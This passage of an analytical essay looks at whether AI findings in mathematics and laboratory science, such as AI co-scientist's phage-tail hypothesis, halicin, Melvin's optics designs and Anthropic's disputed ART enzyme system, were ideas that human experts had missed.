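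In May, Physics World quoted François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company AxiomMath, as saying that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. Bloom said in the same article that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a particularly abstract field. Some results since then have been less like combinatorial search. In August, an internal version of Claude answered a question about eighty years old with a 120-page proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can cover it with patches of complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. Yang-Hui He believes that mathematicians accept the proof, largely because Claude also translated it into Lean.

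That shows how far AI's range has widened in a few months. A Lean certificate confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but it can't show whether the method is new. To find that out, specialists have to read the proof, compare it with the literature and ask whether they could have written it. They have barely begun that work for the Navier–Stokes proof and most of the 722 manuscripts.

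## What do AI findings in laboratory science show?

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But in laboratory science, testing a hypothesis about bacteria means growing them and running experiments that can take years and cost far more than coming up with the hypothesis.

Laboratory scientists have more ideas than they can test, and they never pursue most of them. A mathematician who had thought of using the von Mangoldt weights on primitive sets could have checked the idea in an afternoon and would probably have published it. A biologist who thinks of a possible mechanism may mention it in a grant application that gets rejected and never return to it. A search of the published literature is therefore more likely to miss human ideas in biology than in mathematics.

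An AI can also save time without having any new ideas. Suppose a laboratory has thought of 40 possible explanations for a result, one of them is right, and each takes three months to test. If the laboratory tested them in random order, it would take about five years on average to find the right one. If an AI could reliably put the right one among the first five, the average would fall to nine months.

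### Bacterial DNA that borrows tails

The best-known case involves AI co-scientist, a Google system described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025). It uses several agents built on the Gemini 2.0 language model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them by comparing pairs.

José Penadés of Imperial College London studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria by imitating viruses. A phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria, often has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. Penadés's group had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species, which was puzzling because most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria. The group's experiments showed that the heads leave the cell without tails and then join tails from various phages,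 and the tail determines which species the cf-PICI can enter.

Before publishing this finding, the group gave AI co-scientist a one-page description of the problem. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, ranking highest the idea that cf-PICIs spread to new species by using the tails of different phages. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) report the match in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*. Penadés told the BBC that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

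Much of the press compared the system's two days with the group's decade of work. But the group had published a key part of the answer in 2023, in Alqurainy and colleagues' *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist (2025) that the system had been given this paper. Penadés told him that all the pieces had already been published and that the system had put them together.

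The group had assumed that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, but later found that its heads could also pick up tails outside the cell. The AI may have reached the answer because it ignored the assumption that had held people back, much as GPT-5.4 Pro avoided the usual first step on primitive sets. Experts had the means to find the idea and did find it. About two years passed between the 2023 paper and the announcement of the finished experiments. Two years is therefore a fairer figure for human time than ten, though it includes laboratory work that the AI did not do.

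Penadés said that one of the other four hypotheses was new to his group, which had started working on it. That hypothesis is a better candidate for an idea that experts had not had, although it may turn out to be wrong.

### Choosing among known drugs

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used the same system to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. According to New Scientist, two of the three drugs that the AI chose showed promise in laboratory-grown liver tissue, while neither of the two that Peltz chose did. Another researcher told the magazine that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis, so the AI contributed at most a better choice of drugs. Five drugs are too few to show that it did, because if two of the five work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

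The case of the antibiotic *halicin* provides stronger evidence that AI can help to choose compounds. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 5% stopped its growth. They trained a neural network on these results to predict from a compound's structure whether it would stop growth, then applied it to about 6,100 compounds in a library of drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds that the team tested, 51 stopped growth, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked.

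Halicin was one of the 51. Chemists had made it by 2009 under the name SU3327, as an inhibitor of the enzyme JNK, and researchers had investigated it as a diabetes treatment. It killed many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist most antibiotics, and it cleared two infections in mice.

Experts also knew that some of its chemical relatives kill microbes. Stokes and colleagues note that it resembles a family of antiparasitic drugs and, more distantly, the antibiotic metronidazole. All carry a nitro group, one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms. Nitazoxanide, which shares halicin's nitrothiazole ring, is an approved treatment for intestinal parasites. Doctors had also tried it in patients with *Clostridioides difficile*, one of the two infections that halicin cleared in mice. A chemist could therefore have had good reason to test SU3327 on that bacterium. Halicin's effect on bacteria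 such as *E. coli* was more surprising, because drugs of this type mostly work on microbes that live without oxygen.

The team could have found halicin without AI, however, because the library was only 2.6 times as large as the set it had already tested by hand. The library would fit on 16 standard 384-well plates, and any well-equipped laboratory could have tested all of it within weeks. Experts had overlooked halicin, a candidate diabetes drug, because nobody had tried it on bacteria. In its next search, by contrast, the team used the network to examine more than 107 million structures from an online database, which would have filled about 280,000 plates. The team then tested 23 of them and found eight active compounds.

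Halicin appears never to have reached human trials. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish and cures mice still has to be safe and reach the infection in people, and most fail. Researchers did adopt the screening method, which Stokes and others have since used to find further compounds.

### Experiments that a computer designed

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote Melvin, a program that designed physics experiments. It combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept the useful ones. Some of its designs worked for reasons Krenn didn't understand at first. By analysing one, he and his colleagues developed a technique they called *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017). It can entangle several particles, meaning link their quantum states, using particle pairs that aren't entangled to begin with.

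The main trick dates from 1991, when Xin-Yu Zou, Li-Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel put two crystals in a row, each of which could emit a pair of photons. They aligned the path of one photon from the first crystal with that of its counterpart from the second, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon on that path had come from. The other photons from the two crystals interfered with each other only when the paths were aligned.

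Physicists already knew this experiment. Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna, which Krenn belonged to, used it in 2014 to take pictures of objects with light that had never touched them. But people used it to build up entanglement among many particles in this way only after reading the program's design. This is a clear example of experts overlooking an idea, because even specialists familiar with the experiment missed this use.

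Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) applied similar methods to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. These detectors split a laser beam between two long arms and compare the returning light, because a passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts. The program began with a large grid of possible components and adjusted their properties to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible. It produced 50 designs that beat a leading plan for a next-generation detector, at least in simulations and for some kinds of signal, but none of them has been built.

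According to Quanta Magazine (2025), one early design puzzled Adhikari's team for months. The program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main detector and the point where the light leaves. The team concluded that the design probably relied on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades before but nobody had pursued in experiments. Adhikari said that they had really needed the AI.

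The article doesn't name the principles, but one that fits is the *speed meter*, which Vladimir Braginsky and Farid Khalili proposed in 1990. The laser light used to measure the mirrors also gives them small random pushes, which disturb later measurements of their positions. In a speed meter the light reflects off each mirror twice, with opposite effects on the final signal, so the signal depends on the mirror's speed and the two pushes largely cancel out. If this is the right principle, the claim that nobody had pursued it is overstated. Theorists, including Braginsky and Khalili, had designed kilometre-scale versions by the early 2000s, some with an extra cavity to store the light, and a group in Glasgow later worked on a small prototype.

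The speed meter is better described as a known idea that experts had put aside because of its cost. A group cannot add a three-kilometre ring to a detector just to see whether it helps. The program could compare thousands of layouts at almost no cost, but only because people had written an accurate simulator and decided which components to allow.

### The enzyme system that two groups claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found an enzyme system in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and its gene sits next to another gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".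 CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was also first noticed as an unusual row of repeats in bacterial DNA.

About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 and narrowed them down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed tandem repeats and reported them for human review, and Anthropic's biologists then analysed and tested the finding. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a phage makes a lot of RNA from the repeats during infection, in separate units. They named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does.

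Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* on a phage called MarsHill. That paper also described a non-coding region beside the gene. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the enzyme but says Claude appears to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

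Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group calls the systems "jumbotrons". Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he called the finding "essentially the same" and told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that it concerned the same genes in the same viruses. He had not published the work, but elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that he had used Claude heavily and given it access to drafts of his thesis, shared laboratory folders and emails.

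Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He says his material may have ended up in the model's training data, but he thinks it more likely that the company's scientists knew more in advance and guided the search more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

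The evidence in the preprint counts somewhat against a leak. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), Anthropic repeated the search ten times with the same instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats. A model that had learned of the system from Mestre's drafts would probably have found them more often, though it could have failed to use a faint memory. The log of the successful run also shows that the agent noticed the repeats in the raw DNA, counted them and measured the gaps before it searched the literature.

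Anthropic also gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in a file and the model had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because the model never read enough of the DNA to see more than one repeat. The repeats are therefore easy to see for anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA, and the hard part is deciding to read it. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that the usual programs for searching large databases look only for features specified in advance, and that experts have time to read only a small part of the rest.

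Biologists disagree about whether this amounts to a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, cites a biologist who argues that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Mestre says the systems are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template, and that they are nothing like CRISPR. If his unpublished results support this, his group was ahead of Anthropic on the harder part, working out what the systems do.

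### Why the same pattern keeps appearing

| AI's idea | Closest earlier human work | Years between | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA uses tails from many phages (2025) | Tail-stealing, 2023 | 2 | Drop one assumption |
| Halicin kills bacteria (2020) | The same compound, by 2009 | 11 | Test it on bacteria |
| Entanglement by path identity (2017) | Zou, Wang and Mandel, 1991 | 26 | Use it for a new purpose |
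| Detector with an extra ring (2025) | Probably the speed meter, 1990 | 35 | Find a layout worth its cost |
| Repeats beside the enzyme (2026) | The MarsHill paper, 2021 | 5 | Read the neighbouring DNA |

People already had most of each idea, but the length of these gaps, like the age of a mathematical problem, does not show how long experts would have taken to reach the rest. Researchers did not spend the eleven-year gap for SU3327 trying to find out whether it killed bacteria. Most of these ideas lacked attention or a reason to pay for the test, as did Swanson's suggestion of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome.

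The pattern also arises partly from how scientists choose what to test. An AI can list thousands of hypotheses, but experts test only those that seem plausible to them, which are usually close to something they already know. For example, nobody tested the most "alien" of Sourati and Evans's suggestions for COVID-19 drugs. If some AI systems are already producing hypotheses that experts would never have had, those hypotheses are the least likely to be tested. The successes therefore can't show how far an AI's ideas extend beyond human ones.

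### Unpublished results as natural experiments

When an AI reaches a result that a person has already found but not published, the match is close to a natural experiment. The person worked without the AI's answer, so a confirmed match shows that people could find the idea. Laboratory notebooks, emails and thesis drafts can also show when they found it, which avoids relying on experts' guesses about how long the problem would take.

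Penadés's result is the cleanest example in laboratory science. Mestre's is harder to date. The Insider, summarising a New York Times story, says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. According to elDiarioAR, the group had identified and characterised both in 2022. The date of the RNA work matters because Mestre has used Anthropic's models constantly for the past three years. The 2022 work predates that, but if the group identified the RNAs later, Claude may have helped with that part of the human discovery, which would then not show what people could do without an AI assistant.

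Matches could also be used to estimate how quickly people would reach such ideas without AI. Suppose people would reach an idea of a certain kind at a constant rate of r a year, and usually publish it L years later. If nobody has published the idea when an AI announces it, the chance that somebody has already reached it is 1 − e^(−rL). If 10% of such announcements had an unpublished match and L were two years, r would be about 5% a year. People would then have had about a 65% chance of reaching a typical idea of this kind within twenty years.

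No one has the data to measure properly how often scientists had already reached an AI's finding on their own. That would take a full list of AI findings, including dull ones, and a way to ask every relevant laboratory about its unpublished work. At present, scientists come forward mainly when a company makes headlines, and a scientist who recalls an old idea after seeing the AI's version may remember the two as more similar than they were. Dated files avoid this problem, so a thesis draft from 2025 is much better evidence than a recollection from 2026.

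Penadés's test has a different weakness from Mestre's. Penadés already knew the answer to the question he chose, so the test, like First Proof, could only show whether the AI would reach an idea a human had already had. Scientists who try the same thing and get a useless answer also have little reason to report it.

### What people put into the prompt

When an AI's idea matches a human one, the AI may not have reached it independently. The people who wrote the prompt for AI co-scientist knew the answer. Even a fair summary from them could have helped the AI, because people who know which facts matter tend to include those and leave out the rest. The prompt framed the question around one family of DNA elements and came with the paper on tail-stealing. The idea that these elements use phage tails should therefore be credited to Penadés's group, and the AI's contribution was extending it to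 the tails of phages from other species.

People also contributed at the start and end of Anthropic's search. They told the agents to look at reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that had already proved useful in biotechnology. According to Sabah, Mestre argues that this was a narrow problem and that experts had already prepared the data. At the end, people chose one of the 20 final candidates to take into the laboratory, a choice that amounts to about 4.3 bits in Gowers's terms. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that AI is good at a "needle in a haystack search".

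Even with this help, an agent could have been the first at Anthropic to notice the repeats, as claimed. But we can't treat the discovery as one the AI would have made from a database alone, and the ten failed reruns suggest that even the same help was usually not enough.

Private files are a more serious problem because they can contain the entire idea. Many scientists now connect an AI assistant to their shared folders, messages and drafts, so a hypothesis it suggests may restate a note that a colleague wrote two years earlier. A log of everything the model read before making the suggestion would usually be enough to tell whether this happened.

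No log records what text a model absorbed in training, so the useful clues are details that only one source contains. Mestre's group had its own name for the systems and presumably its own names for their parts, so Anthropic could search its training data for these names and let an outside reviewer confirm the result. If the search found them, the agents' discovery would no longer count as independent.
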